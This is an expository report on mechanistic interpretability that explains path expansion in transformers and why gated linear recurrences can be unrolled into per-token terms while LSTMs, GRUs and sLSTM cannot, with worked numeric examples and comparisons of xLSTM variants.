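# Why nonlinear recurrent networks resist path expansion, and how far they can be linearized

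## What is path expansion, and what does it need from a model?

Path expansion rewrites a neural network's output as a sum of terms, one for each route from an input token (a word or piece of a word) through the network's components to the output. The method comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to recover the computation a trained network performs from its weights and internal activity. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set it out for transformers, the architecture of most current language models, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and noted that others had derived much of the algebra before them.

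Unlike a transformer, a recurrent neural network reads a sequence one token at a time and carries a vector of fixed size, the hidden state, from each token to the next. At step t, it computes the new hidden state hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ) from the previous hidden state and the input xₜ, using the same function F at every step. Whatever it retains about the earlier text has to fit in the hidden state. The LSTM of 1997 and the later GRU are the classic examples. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) also counts newer language models such as Mamba and RWKV as recurrent, because they generate text with constant memory and in time proportional to its length.

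Most of these networks use gates. A gate is a vector of multipliers, computed from the data, that scales what the network keeps, writes or reads. A multiplier of 0 removes the content in its coordinate, and a multiplier of 1 leaves it unchanged.

In 1991, Elman used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to follow the hidden state of a small recurrent network word by word through a sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that recounts this work, still lists transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

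Path expansion depends on linearity. A function f is a linear map if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) and if scaling the input scales the output by the same factor. Multiplication by a fixed matrix is the standard example. When the input to a linear map is a sum of several sources, each source contributes a definite share of the output. The output of a nonlinear function can't be divided this way. For example, the ReLU, a common function in neural networks, returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Its output for 3 + (−2) is 1, but its outputs for 3 and −2 separately are 3 and 0, which add up to 3.

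### A transformer with one attention layer

Elhage and colleagues began with a transformer reduced to a single attention layer. An embedding matrix E turns each token into a vector. Several attention heads then copy information between positions and add it to the vector already there. Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream. Finally, an unembedding matrix U converts the total at each position into logits, one score for every possible next token.

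An attention head has two jobs. It decides how much position i should draw from each earlier position j, and it moves a vector from j to i in that proportion. Write Aʰᵢⱼ for the weight that head h gives to position j when it works on position i; the full table of these weights is the head's attention pattern. Write Mʰ for the matrix that the head applies to whatever it moves. With xⱼ as the vector that identifies token j, the logits at position i are

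logitsᵢ = U ( E xᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ Mʰ E xⱼ ).

Path expansion multiplies out the bracket:

logitsᵢ = U E xᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ (U Mʰ E) xⱼ.

The term U E xᵢ is the direct route from the current token to the output. It bypasses every head, so it can only represent which token tends to follow which. Every other term is a route from one token j through one head h to the output, and the matrix U Mʰ E gives the effect of every possible source token on every possible next token.

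The expansion above treats the weights Aʰᵢⱼ as constants, but the model computes them from the tokens with a softmax, a nonlinear function that turns a row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Elhage and colleagues justify this treatment with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns forced into place. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, and the sum above is exact. The rest of this report depends on this step of fixing a data-dependent quantity at the value it took in one run.

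The attention pattern is explained separately. Before the softmax, the score between two positions is a product of the form xᵢᵀ Eᵀ Sʰ E xⱼ, where Sʰ is another weight matrix of the head. This gives a second table over pairs of tokens, which shows which tokens attend to which. Together, the two tables imply testable predictions. If a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at", because one table determines only which earlier word the head attends to and the other determines only which next words that earlier word promotes. Elhage and colleagues frequently saw such errors in their models' heads.

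With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one head's output table has about 2.5 billion entries, too many to read, so the tables have to be summarized. A statistic based on eigenvalues suggested that 10 of the 12 heads in one model were mostly copying, meaning they raised the probability of the token they attended to. The researchers compare their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression by looking at its weights. The algorithm is no longer a mystery, but it is too large for anyone to hold in their head.

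Layer normalization, which rescales each vector before it enters a layer, complicates path expansion in real transformers. Every step except the division by the vector's standard deviation can be folded into the neighbouring matrices. That division multiplies everything on a path by a single number, which the analyst can hold fixed along with the attention patterns.

### What a second layer adds

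With two attention layers, the heads of the second read a residual stream to which the first has already written. In outline the model is now a product, U (1 + H₂)(1 + H₁) E, where H₁ and H₂ stand for the summed heads of each layer and 1 stands for passing a layer by. Multiplying out gives

U E + U H₁ E + U H₂ E + U H₂ H₁ E.

With two layers, there is again a direct route, along with routes through one head in either layer and routes through a head in the first layer followed by a head in the second. Elhage and colleagues call each such pair of heads a virtual attention head because it behaves like a single head. Its attention pattern is the product of the pair's patterns, and its matrix is the product of their matrices. For example, two heads in successive layers that each look at the previous token form a virtual head that looks two tokens back.

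With 12 heads per layer, the expansion of a two-layer model has 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 terms, one for each kind of route, and that of a three-layer model has 2,197. To find out how much the routes through more than one head (virtual heads) matter, Elhage and colleagues ran a two-layer model repeatedly with its attention patterns held at their recorded values. In each run they replaced the heads' outputs with those saved from the previous run, which limits how many heads any route can pass through. The change in prediction error from one run to the next measures what the longer routes contribute. The virtual heads contributed little in this model, so the single-head terms were the ones worth studying. The researchers warn that larger models may differ.

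The second layer's attention scores depend on what the first layer wrote, which the expansion of the logits cannot show. The scores can be expanded in the same way, but each term then involves two paths, one into the attending position and one into the position it attends to. The researchers used this expansion to explain induction heads, which search the context for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. The search works because a first-layer head has already written information about the preceding token into each position.

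### Three requirements

Elhage and colleagues do not draw up a list of conditions that a model must meet, but their derivation rests on three.

One requirement of path expansion is linearity. Once we fix certain numbers, the model must apply only linear maps and additions to the content it carries from place to place. In an attention-only transformer, that content is the residual stream, and the fixed numbers are the attention weights and normalization scales.

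Linearity alone is easy to obtain, because any function that acts on single numbers becomes linear if enough is held fixed. The ReLU above received 3 + (−2) = 1 and returned 1, so we can treat it as multiplying its input by 1, hold that multiplier fixed, and credit 3 to one source and −2 to the other. These shares add up to the output, but the multiplier depended on the sum we were trying to divide. If the second source had been −4, the multiplier would have been 0 and the first source would have been credited with nothing. Path expansion therefore also requires separability, which means that the fixed quantities can be analysed in their own right as functions of the layer's input. Attention weights meet this requirement because the scores behind them form a table over pairs of tokens, and because the matrix that determines where a head attends is separate from the matrix that determines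 what it moves.

The remaining requirement is readability, which means that the terms must be few, or regular enough for a person or a program to summarize. An exact sum over billions of unrelated paths explains no more than the original network. Unlike the other two requirements, readability is a matter of degree. The test with the replaced head outputs shows how to support a claim of readability by experiment.

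### A recurrence that qualifies

Some recurrent networks meet all three. The simplest kind is the diagonal linear recurrence,

hₜ = aₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + bₜ,

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. At each step the network scales every coordinate of the old hidden state by its own number, taken from the gate aₜ, and adds a new vector bₜ. No coordinate ever influences another. Start with h₀ = 0 and substitute the equation into itself. The second state is h₂ = a₂ ⊙ b₁ + b₂, the third is h₃ = a₃ ⊙ a₂ ⊙ b₁ + a₃ ⊙ b₂ + b₃, and in general

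hₜ = Σᵢ (aᵢ₊₁ ⊙ … ⊙ aₜ) ⊙ bᵢ.

The hidden state is a sum over tokens. Each token's term is the vector it added to the state, multiplied by every later gate. The product of those gates is the token's source weight, which acts like an attention weight in a transformer, except that each coordinate has its own weight.

Take a hidden state with two coordinates and three tokens. Let the tokens write b₁ = (4, 2), b₂ = (2, 1) and b₃ = (1, 3), and let the gates be a₂ = (0.5, 1) and a₃ = (0.5, 0). Running the recurrence gives h₁ = (4, 2), then h₂ = (0.5·4 + 2, 1·2 + 1) = (4, 3), then h₃ = (0.5·4 + 1, 0·3 + 3) = (3, 3). The unrolled form reaches the same state by adding up the tokens:

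| Token | What it wrote | Source weight at step 3 | Contribution to h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 2) | (0.25, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (0.5, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 3) | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Sum | | | (3, 3) |

In the first coordinate, all three tokens contribute equally to the final value, although token 1 wrote four times as much as token 3. In the second coordinate, token 3's gate erased everything written before it.

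Linearity holds here once the gates are fixed, but separability depends on how the gates are computed. In Griffin, a recurrent language model from 2024, the gate at each step depends on the layer's input around that step and not on the old hidden state. One can therefore work out what any input would make the network forget without knowing what the network had stored. If the gates depended on hₜ₋₁, the source weights of early tokens would depend on the contents of the memory, and fixing them would hide part of the recurrence itself. Even when the gates depend only on the input, tokens still affect each other's contributions. In the example, replacing token 2 changes a₂, which changes the contribution of token 1 although token 1 is the same. The decomposition is exact for one run, and a full explanation must also cover how the gates are computed, just as a full explanation of a transformer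 must cover how its attention patterns are computed.

A layer has one term per earlier token, and multiplying all the source weights at step t by aₜ₊₁ gives the weights of the same tokens at step t + 1. Stacked layers compose as attention layers do, and the number of routes grows in the same way.

*Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024) unrolls Griffin this way and arranges the source weights in a triangular matrix that looks like an attention pattern. It does the same for Mamba and RWKV, and includes the surrounding parts of each layer, such as short convolutions and output gates. For Mamba, maps built from these matrices did better on tests of explanation than an earlier version that left out the surrounding parts. This is decent evidence that the matrices track which inputs matter, but weaker evidence about mechanism,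 because the fuller matrices also hold the multipliers of ordinary activation functions fixed, which is the easy kind of linearity described above.

The property that makes these models easy to unroll also makes them fast to train. Two steps of a diagonal linear recurrence equal one longer step of the same form, with gate aₜ₊₁ ⊙ aₜ and input aₜ₊₁ ⊙ bₜ + bₜ₊₁, so a computer can group the steps in any way and combine many at once. According to Paulo and colleagues, this property, called associativity, allows Mamba and RWKV to train in parallel across a sequence.

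### The same obstacle in transformers

Full transformers do not meet the linearity requirement either. Between its attention layers, a standard transformer has multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which work on each position separately. An MLP multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU or GeLU to each of the resulting numbers (its neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix. Elhage and colleagues could expand the paths into a neuron and, in the last layer, the paths from a neuron to the logits, but not the paths through it. By their count, MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

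One could fix each neuron's multiplier for a given input and continue the expansion. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain the drawbacks of this in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. The resulting connections are valid only for that input. If a signal for Polish surnames activates some later signal on one sentence, the fixed multipliers don't show whether English surnames would also activate it, or whether Polish surnames always do. Individual neurons are also hard to interpret, because many respond to unrelated things.

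Dunefsky and colleagues addressed this by replacing the MLP with a transcoder, a wider network trained to reproduce the MLP's output while only a few of its units, called features, are active at a time. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is then the product of the earlier feature's input-dependent activation and a fixed dot product of two weight vectors, which restores separability. In a blind comparison on a language model with 410 million parameters, they judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 for sparse autoencoders, the standard tool at the time.

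In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a whole replacement model on this idea, with features that can write to the MLP outputs of all later layers. Run on its own, the largest version for an 18-layer model picked the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts that excluded easy cases. To match the original exactly on a single prompt, they fix the attention patterns and normalization scales and add a correction term wherever the features miss something. Effects between active features are then linear. An exact match in output does not guarantee the same mechanism, so they also perturbed both models and compared the results. One layer later the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew with every further layer. Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out why the model attends to particular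 tokens. When a model completes a second "Aunt" with "Sally", their graph shows only that "Sally" occurred earlier, not the match on "Aunt" that made the model attend there.

This is still current practice. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that reads images and text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to image generators, where the effects between features are linear only for a fixed set of active features. Researchers disagree about whether the trained features are worth the effort of training them. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders and found that in late layers roughly half of all feature activity, and sometimes much more, came from features that closely copy a single MLP neuron. When they kept only the most active neurons and added one trained linear correction, the result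 preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the MLP's raw output less accurately. Transcoders did better on narrow concepts. For specific two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded to the right phrase about 76% of the time, and the best-matching neuron almost never did. Both methods leave the nonlinearity in place, and the analyst handles it by keeping few units active and fixing which ones they are.

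In a transformer, each MLP acts within one position, once per layer, so an attention head can move a vector between positions without it passing through an MLP. LSTMs and GRUs put nonlinear functions inside the recurrence, so information from the first token of a text may have to pass through them 99 times in a single layer to reach the hundredth.

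## Where do LSTMs, GRUs and sLSTM become nonlinear in their own state?

An LSTM carries two vectors from token to token. The cell state cₜ is its long-term memory. The hidden state hₜ is a filtered copy of that memory, which the layer sends both to the next layer and to its own next step. Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2024), in *xLSTM*, write the update at each token as six equations, in which xₜ is the vector that reaches the layer at token t:

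| Quantity | Equation | Where the state enters |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | zₜ = tanh(Wᶻxₜ + Rᶻhₜ₋₁ + bᶻ) | hₜ₋₁ inside tanh |
| Input gate | iₜ = σ(Wⁱxₜ + Rⁱhₜ₋₁ + bⁱ) | hₜ₋₁ inside σ |
| Forget gate | fₜ = σ(Wᶠxₜ + Rᶠhₜ₋₁ + bᶠ) | hₜ₋₁ inside σ |
| Output gate | oₜ = σ(Wᵒxₜ + Rᵒhₜ₋₁ + bᵒ) | hₜ₋₁ inside σ |
| Cell state | cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ zₜ | cₜ₋₁ times a gate |
| Hidden state | hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ) | cₜ inside tanh |

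The sigmoid σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to between −1 and 1. The matrices W multiply the layer's input, and the recurrent matrices R multiply the previous hidden state. W, R and the bias vectors b stay the same at every step.

Taken alone, the cell-state equation has the form of the diagonal linear recurrence, with fₜ as the multiplier and iₜ ⊙ zₜ as the added vector. The original LSTM was designed to add to its memory instead of recomputing it so that the training signal would not fade as it travelled back through many steps, as it did in older recurrent networks. But fₜ, iₜ and zₜ all depend on hₜ₋₁, which is computed from cₜ₋₁, so the multiplier and the added vector both change with what the cell has already stored.

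Old content can stay in the cell state from step to step, changed only by the forget gates' scaling. To influence what the cell keeps, writes or outputs at the next step, it has to pass through the tanh in the hidden state, a recurrent matrix, and then a sigmoid or another tanh. Multiplication by the gates is also nonlinear. Even if a forget gate were a linear function of the hidden state, fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ wouldn't be linear in earlier tokens, because both factors depend on them. Some versions of the LSTM also let the cell state affect a gate directly, as with the output gate in *Batch Normalized Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015).

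### The GRU

The GRU of 2014 drops the separate cell state and uses two gates, an update gate uₜ and a reset gate rₜ:

uₜ = σ(Wᵘxₜ + Rᵘhₜ₋₁ + bᵘ)

rₜ = σ(Wʳxₜ + Rʳhₜ₋₁ + bʳ)

zₜ = tanh(Wᶻxₜ + Rᶻ(rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + bᶻ)

hₜ = (1 − uₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + uₜ ⊙ zₜ

(Some papers swap the roles of uₜ and 1 − uₜ.) The GRU's hidden state is also its memory, so there is no tanh between them. The previous state still enters both gates through a sigmoid and the candidate through a tanh. The reset gate, which itself depends on hₜ₋₁, also multiplies hₜ₋₁ before the candidate's tanh.

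*FlashRNN* (Pöppel, Beck and Hochreiter, 2024) describes LSTMs, GRUs and sLSTM in one form, as part of a software library for running such networks quickly. At each step, the network multiplies the previous hidden state by one matrix for each gate and one for the candidate, and adds the input. It then applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate of the results. The matrix multiplication is called memory mixing because it lets what one coordinate has stored affect another.

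Consecutive matrices combine into one matrix, and consecutive coordinate-by-coordinate functions combine into one such function. When the two alternate, their order can't be swapped to bring the matrices together, so a hundred steps can't be combined into fewer.

### sLSTM

Beck and colleagues introduced xLSTM to scale the LSTM to the size of current language models. Its sLSTM layers keep the LSTM's vector memory, and its mLSTM layers replace it with a matrix.

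sLSTM keeps the candidate, the three gates and the cell-state equation of the LSTM, with hₜ₋₁ in the same four places. It changes the functions. The input gate is now an exponential, iₜ = exp(Wⁱxₜ + Rⁱhₜ₋₁ + bⁱ), and the forget gate may be an exponential or a sigmoid. An exponential gate can be far larger than 1, so the layer needs a second running total to keep its output in range. This is the normalizer state nₜ:

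nₜ = fₜ ⊙ nₜ₋₁ + iₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ (cₜ / nₜ)

The division is elementwise and replaces the LSTM's tanh. Let wⱼ = iⱼ ⊙ fⱼ₊₁ ⊙ … ⊙ fₜ, the input gate at step j times every later forget gate. If both totals start at zero, cₜ is the sum of wⱼ ⊙ zⱼ over all steps, and nₜ is the sum of the wⱼ. Their ratio is a weighted average of all the candidates so far, with weights that sum to 1, as in a softmax. Every candidate lies between −1 and 1, so the average does too.

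The exponential gate lets the network replace a stored value when a more important one arrives. Suppose one coordinate stores a candidate of 0.5 with an input gate of exp(0) = 1, and then a more important token arrives with a candidate of −0.8 and an input gate of exp(3) ≈ 20.1. Even with the forget gate fully open at 1, the state becomes (0.5 − 16.07) / 21.09 ≈ −0.74, and the new candidate has 95% of the weight. An LSTM can't write with a gate above 1, so it has to erase the old value with the forget gate. Beck and colleagues tested this with a task in which the network scans a sequence for the vector most similar to a reference. The LSTM had trouble replacing a stored answer with a better one, and xLSTM did not.

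Because exp(a + b) = exp(a)·exp(b), the exponential input gate splits exactly into a factor from the current input, a factor from the previous hidden state and a constant, whereas a sigmoid gate does not. This helps analysis only a little, because the hidden-state factor exp(Rⁱhₜ₋₁) still depends on the whole history, so the gate is no easier to understand as a function of the tokens.

Exponentials can also overflow a computer's number format. sLSTM therefore has a second extra quantity, the stabilizer state mₜ, which is the larger of log fₜ + mₜ₋₁ and log iₜ. The layer uses it to divide the gates by powers of e that keep them small. In the example above, m₂ = 3, the rescaled input gate is 1 and the rescaled forget gate is about 0.05. The cell state becomes 0.025 − 0.8 = −0.775, the normalizer becomes 1.05, and the ratio is again −0.74. The rescaling multiplies cₜ and nₜ by the same number,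 which cancels in the division. Beck and colleagues prove that the rescaling changes neither the network's output nor its gradients, so the stabilizer can be ignored when explaining what the layer computes.

The recurrent matrices of sLSTM are block-diagonal, so they divide the hidden state into groups, called heads, and mix coordinates only within a head. With 1,024 coordinates and four heads, each matrix has four blocks of 256 by 256, or 262,144 weights, compared with about a million for a full matrix. Within a layer, each head is a separate recurrence that can be studied without the others. Each head is still nonlinear in its own state, and it is still fairly large, with 256 coordinates feeding each other's gates in this example.

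### mLSTM

The other xLSTM layer has no recurrent matrices at all. It stores a matrix Cₜ, and it computes its gates, and the vectors it stores and looks up, from the current input alone:

Cₜ = fₜCₜ₋₁ + iₜvₜkₜᵀ

Here fₜ and iₜ are single numbers, and vₜ and kₜ are vectors called the value and the key. The product vₜkₜᵀ is a matrix that stores the pair: if we multiply it by another vector q, the result is vₜ scaled by the dot product kₜ·q. To read the memory, the layer computes a query qₜ from the input and forms Cₜqₜ. Unrolling the recurrence gives

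Cₜqₜ = Σⱼ (fⱼ₊₁ ⋯ fₜ) iⱼ (kⱼ·qₜ) vⱼ.

Each earlier token contributes its value times a single number, its source weight. The layer divides the sum of these contributions by a normalizer, which is the sum of the weights alone, and applies an output gate. The normalizer has a minimum value, typically 1, and it too depends only on the layer's input.

This is much closer to an attention head than to an LSTM. The logarithm of the gate part of a source weight is log iⱼ + log fⱼ₊₁ + … + log fₜ, a sum in which each term depends on the input at one position. Beck and colleagues use this form to compute all positions of a text at once during training. The memory mixing in sLSTM prevents both this parallel computation and path expansion, although iterative methods based on linearization offer a way to compute sLSTM in parallel.

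The four layers compare as follows:

| Layer | Do the gates depend on hₜ₋₁? | Does the new content depend on hₜ₋₁? | From memory to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Yes, through σ | Yes, through tanh | tanh, then output gate |
| GRU | Yes, through σ | Yes, through a gate and tanh | The memory is the output |
| sLSTM | Yes, through exp or σ | Yes, through tanh | Division by nₜ, then output gate |
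| mLSTM | No | No | Query, division, then output gate |

### Gates that depend on the layer's own output

The attention pattern of a transformer layer is nonlinear too, but it depends only on the layer's input, which is why the scores in a one-layer model reduce to a table over pairs of tokens. An LSTM has no such table. Its forget gate at step 3 is

f₃ = σ(Wᶠx₃ + Rᶠh₂ + bᶠ), where h₂ = o₂ ⊙ tanh(f₂ ⊙ c₁ + i₂ ⊙ z₂),

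and o₂, f₂, i₂ and z₂ all depend on h₁. So the gate at step 3 depends on the gates at step 2, which depend on the gates at step 1. Substituting one equation into the next gives an expression that gets deeper with every token and never flattens into a sum with one term per token. It also grows very quickly. Since hₜ contains hₜ₋₁ in three gates and a candidate, writing out h₁₀ in full would produce at least 4⁹ = 262,144 copies of h₁.

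Deep transformers also have this problem. The attention pattern in layer 10 depends on the outputs of the first nine layers, which depend on their own attention patterns. This is why attention scores were already harder to expand with two layers than with one. But in a transformer the number of layers limits the depth of this dependence, however long the text is, while in an LSTM the depth grows with the text within every layer.

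In the diagonal recurrence of the previous section, replacing token 2 changes the gate a₂ and the vector b₂ but not a₃. In an LSTM, replacing token 2 changes h₂, which changes the gates and the candidate at every later step. The source weight of token 1 at step 100 could then change because token 2 affected the forget gate at step 60 through the hidden states in between. Holding the gates fixed would hide that influence, so an LSTM's gates fail the separability requirement.

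### A two-step example

The smallest example of the problem has one coordinate, no gates and two inputs:

hₜ = tanh(hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), h₀ = 0.

This is a GRU with both gates stuck at 1, its weights set to 1 and its constants set to 0. It is also what sLSTM becomes with the same weights when its forget gate is 0 and its output gate is 1. Give it x₁ = x₂ = 1, and then remove each input in turn by setting it to 0:

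| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.762 | 0.943 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.762 | 0.642 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.762 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first input alone produces 0.642 and the second alone produces 0.762. Together they should produce 1.404 if their effects simply added up, but tanh can't return a number above 1, and the network reaches only 0.943. The difference,

0.943 − 0.642 − 0.762 = −0.461,

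is the interaction term. It exists only when both inputs are present, and nothing in the equations assigns it to one of them. Without the tanh the same network would give 2 for both inputs and 1 for each alone, with an interaction term of exactly 0.

The first input's contribution to h₂ depends on whether the second input is present. Adding the first input to an empty sequence raises h₂ from 0 to 0.642, while adding it to a sequence that already contains the second raises h₂ from 0.762 to 0.943, or by 0.181. Likewise, the second input contributes 0.762 without the first and 0.301 with it. Both values are correct for each input, so splitting 0.943 between the two inputs requires a choice, and that choice differs between methods.

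The interaction term changes with the inputs, so it can't be measured once and subtracted. If x₂ is −1 instead of 1, h₂ is −0.234 and the interaction term shrinks to −0.114. With both inputs at 0.1, it is −0.002, about 1% of the output, compared with 49% when both are 1. Tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so a network that keeps its states small will be nearly linear. How nonlinear a recurrence is in practice thus depends on the values its states take, which the architecture alone doesn't determine.

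In an LSTM, the state controls a gate at the next step. Suppose the forget gate is f₃ = σ(10h₂ − 8). With both inputs present, the gate is 0.81 and keeps most of the memory. With only the first input it is 0.17, and with only the second it is 0.41. The fraction of memory kept at step 3 therefore depends on the combination of the two inputs, and so does the contribution of every earlier token that the gate scales.

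We can always write the output exactly as a sum, with one term for each input alone and one for each combination of inputs. Two inputs give the three terms above, while ten give 1,023, of which only ten belong to single inputs. Because such a sum exists for any function, it explains the output only if most of the interaction terms are small or follow a pattern.

### Where these recurrences are in use

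Pöppel and colleagues describe LSTMs and GRUs as still widely used in time-series modelling and reinforcement learning. Beck and colleagues cite flood forecasting and the control of magnetic fields in nuclear fusion experiments as applications. Nonlinear recurrence has done less well in language modelling, even within the xLSTM family.

xLSTM models come with a label such as [7:1], which means seven mLSTM layers for every sLSTM layer. In the original experiments at around 400 million parameters, after training on 15 billion tokens, the model with only mLSTM layers had a perplexity of 13.43 and the [7:1] model 13.48. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.) The model with only sLSTM layers reached 17.70. When Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM 7B*, scaled the design to 7 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion training tokens, they used 32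 mLSTM blocks and no sLSTM. That model still has nonlinear MLPs between its recurrent layers, like a transformer, but its gates depend only on each layer's input. The largest model in the LSTM family that comes up here is therefore one to which the main obstacle of this section doesn't apply.

The case for keeping sLSTM rests on tasks that require tracking a changing state, such as parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s. No single token carries any information about the answer, since each 1 flips it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Beck and colleagues (2024) found that small models with only sLSTM layers scored 1.0, as did an ordinary LSTM. The mLSTM-only model scored 0.04, a transformer 0.03 and Mamba 0.13. Arithmetic with remainders gave similar results. On these tasks, the joint dependence on several tokens that hinders path expansion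 seems to help the network.

Some specialized models do rely on the nonlinear layer, sLSTM. *Bio-xLSTM* (Schmidinger, Schneckenreiter and colleagues, 2024) uses sLSTM blocks in two DNA models for sequences of 1,024 tokens, but mLSTM for sequences of 32,768 tokens and for proteins. *xLSTM-Mixer* (2024), which forecasts several related time series, uses only sLSTM blocks, on the grounds that mLSTM treats the elements of a sequence too independently to learn relations between them directly.

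The most recent comparison, *On Subquadratic Architectures* (Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues, 2026), tests xLSTM against Mamba-2, whose gates are computed from the input alone, and Gated DeltaNet, which adds a rule for overwriting old values. Both appear in recent language models that mix recurrent layers with a few attention layers. Among models of 400 million parameters trained mostly on code, a [7:1] xLSTM with three attention layers did best on code generation in all three training set-ups, by 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points when each model had 64 attempts per problem. In time-series forecasting, a [3:1] xLSTM led from 1 million to 40 million parameters, but Mamba-2 had caught up at 80 million.

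Small models were trained on strings of 128 tokens and tested on strings of up to 2,048. A model with equal numbers of mLSTM and sLSTM layers scored perfectly at every length on parity, remainder arithmetic and tracking permutations of three objects. The mLSTM-only model failed all three, although it was better at counting. A version of Gated DeltaNet whose multipliers can be negative, which lets it flip the sign of a stored value, solved parity at 128 tokens, but its score fell to 0.47 at 2,048.

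I would be cautious about crediting the sLSTM layers with the practical gains, though.

The code-training comparison included no xLSTM without sLSTM layers, so it can't separate their effect from that of the mLSTM layers. When Hartl and colleagues trained less compute-intensive students to imitate a 4-billion-parameter transformer on code, their xLSTM student had only mLSTM layers and still averaged 0.768 across four benchmarks, against 0.756 for the better version of Gated DeltaNet. The researchers belong to the university and company that develop xLSTM, and the margins are small, so an independent replication would be useful.

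## What remains when the gates are held fixed?

An LSTM's gates depend on its own past output, but an analyst can still run the network once, record every gate, and treat the recorded values as constants. The cell-state equation cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ zₜ then unrolls like the diagonal linear recurrence:

cₜ = Σⱼ (fⱼ₊₁ ⊙ … ⊙ fₜ) ⊙ iⱼ ⊙ zⱼ.

The source weight of candidate zⱼ is the input gate at step j times every later forget gate.

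The terms of this sum belong to candidates, however, and a candidate depends on more than one token:

zⱼ = tanh(Wᶻxⱼ + Rᶻhⱼ₋₁ + bᶻ), where hⱼ₋₁ = oⱼ₋₁ ⊙ tanh(cⱼ₋₁).

The state cⱼ₋₁ is a sum of all the earlier candidates. Candidate 50 therefore contains the first 49 inside two nested tanh functions, and each of those contains its own predecessors in the same way. The previous hidden state enters the LSTM in four places, the three gates and the candidate. Fixing the gates removes their dependence on it, but the candidate still depends on it nonlinearly.

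### Fixing the tanh as well

Each tanh acts on one number at a time, so we can replace it by a recorded multiplier, as with the ReLU. Write sₜ for the input to the candidate's tanh, and record the ratios pₜ = tanh(sₜ)/sₜ and qₜ = tanh(cₜ)/cₜ in every coordinate. The update becomes

cₜ = (Fₜ + Gₜ) cₜ₋₁ + dₜ.

Here Fₜ is the diagonal matrix that applies the forget gate, and dₜ = iₜ ⊙ pₜ ⊙ (Wᶻxₜ + bᶻ) is what the current token writes. The matrix Gₜ = diag(iₜ ⊙ pₜ) Rᶻ diag(oₜ₋₁ ⊙ qₜ₋₁) carries old content out through the output gate, through the recurrent matrix, and back in through the candidate. The run is now exactly linear:

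cₜ = Σⱼ (Fₜ + Gₜ)(Fₜ₋₁ + Gₜ₋₁) … (Fⱼ₊₁ + Gⱼ₊₁) dⱼ.

At each step, information either stays in the cell (F) or passes through the recurrent matrix (G). Multiplying out the brackets gives 2ᵗ⁻ʲ routes from token j to the cell state at step t. That is 1,024 routes across ten steps, and about 6 × 10²⁹ from the first token of a text to the hundredth. A diagonal linear recurrence has only the F option, so it has only one route.

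We also can't merge routes that use the recurrent matrix equally often, because F and G don't commute. Forgetting and then mixing gives a different result from mixing and then forgetting. We can multiply the brackets together without expanding them, which gives one matrix for each earlier token. A token's total effect is then easy to compute but hard to interpret, because for a cell with 512 coordinates the matrix has 262,144 entries, while a diagonal recurrence has 512 source weights.

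The two-step network hₜ = tanh(hₜ₋₁ + xₜ) shows the limits of this exactness. With both inputs at 1, the ratio of tanh's output to its input is 0.762 at the first step and tanh(1.762)/1.762 = 0.535 at the second. The first input contributes 0.535 × 0.762 = 0.408 and the second contributes 0.535, which add up to the full output of 0.943. The interaction term of −0.461 no longer appears separately because it is absorbed into the second ratio, which depends on both inputs. If we hold both ratios fixed and change x₂ to 0, the output is 0.408, while the real network gives 0.642. If we change x₂ to −1, the fixed ratios give −0.128 and the real network gives −0.234.

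The count grows faster still if we also follow routes through the gates. *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) examines a two-layer LSTM that has to prefer "run" to "runs" after a plural subject such as "boys". It uses the chain rule to split the subject's influence on the verb into routes. There were 16 routes when the verb came directly after the subject, 6,946 with a prepositional phrase in between, and 41,561 with an adverb as well.

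One route always carried the most influence in the right direction. It runs from the subject through the first layer to the second layer's candidate, then stays in the second layer's cell until the verb. For singular subjects, its share of the positive influence fell from 47% in the shortest sentences to 10% and then 7% in longer ones.

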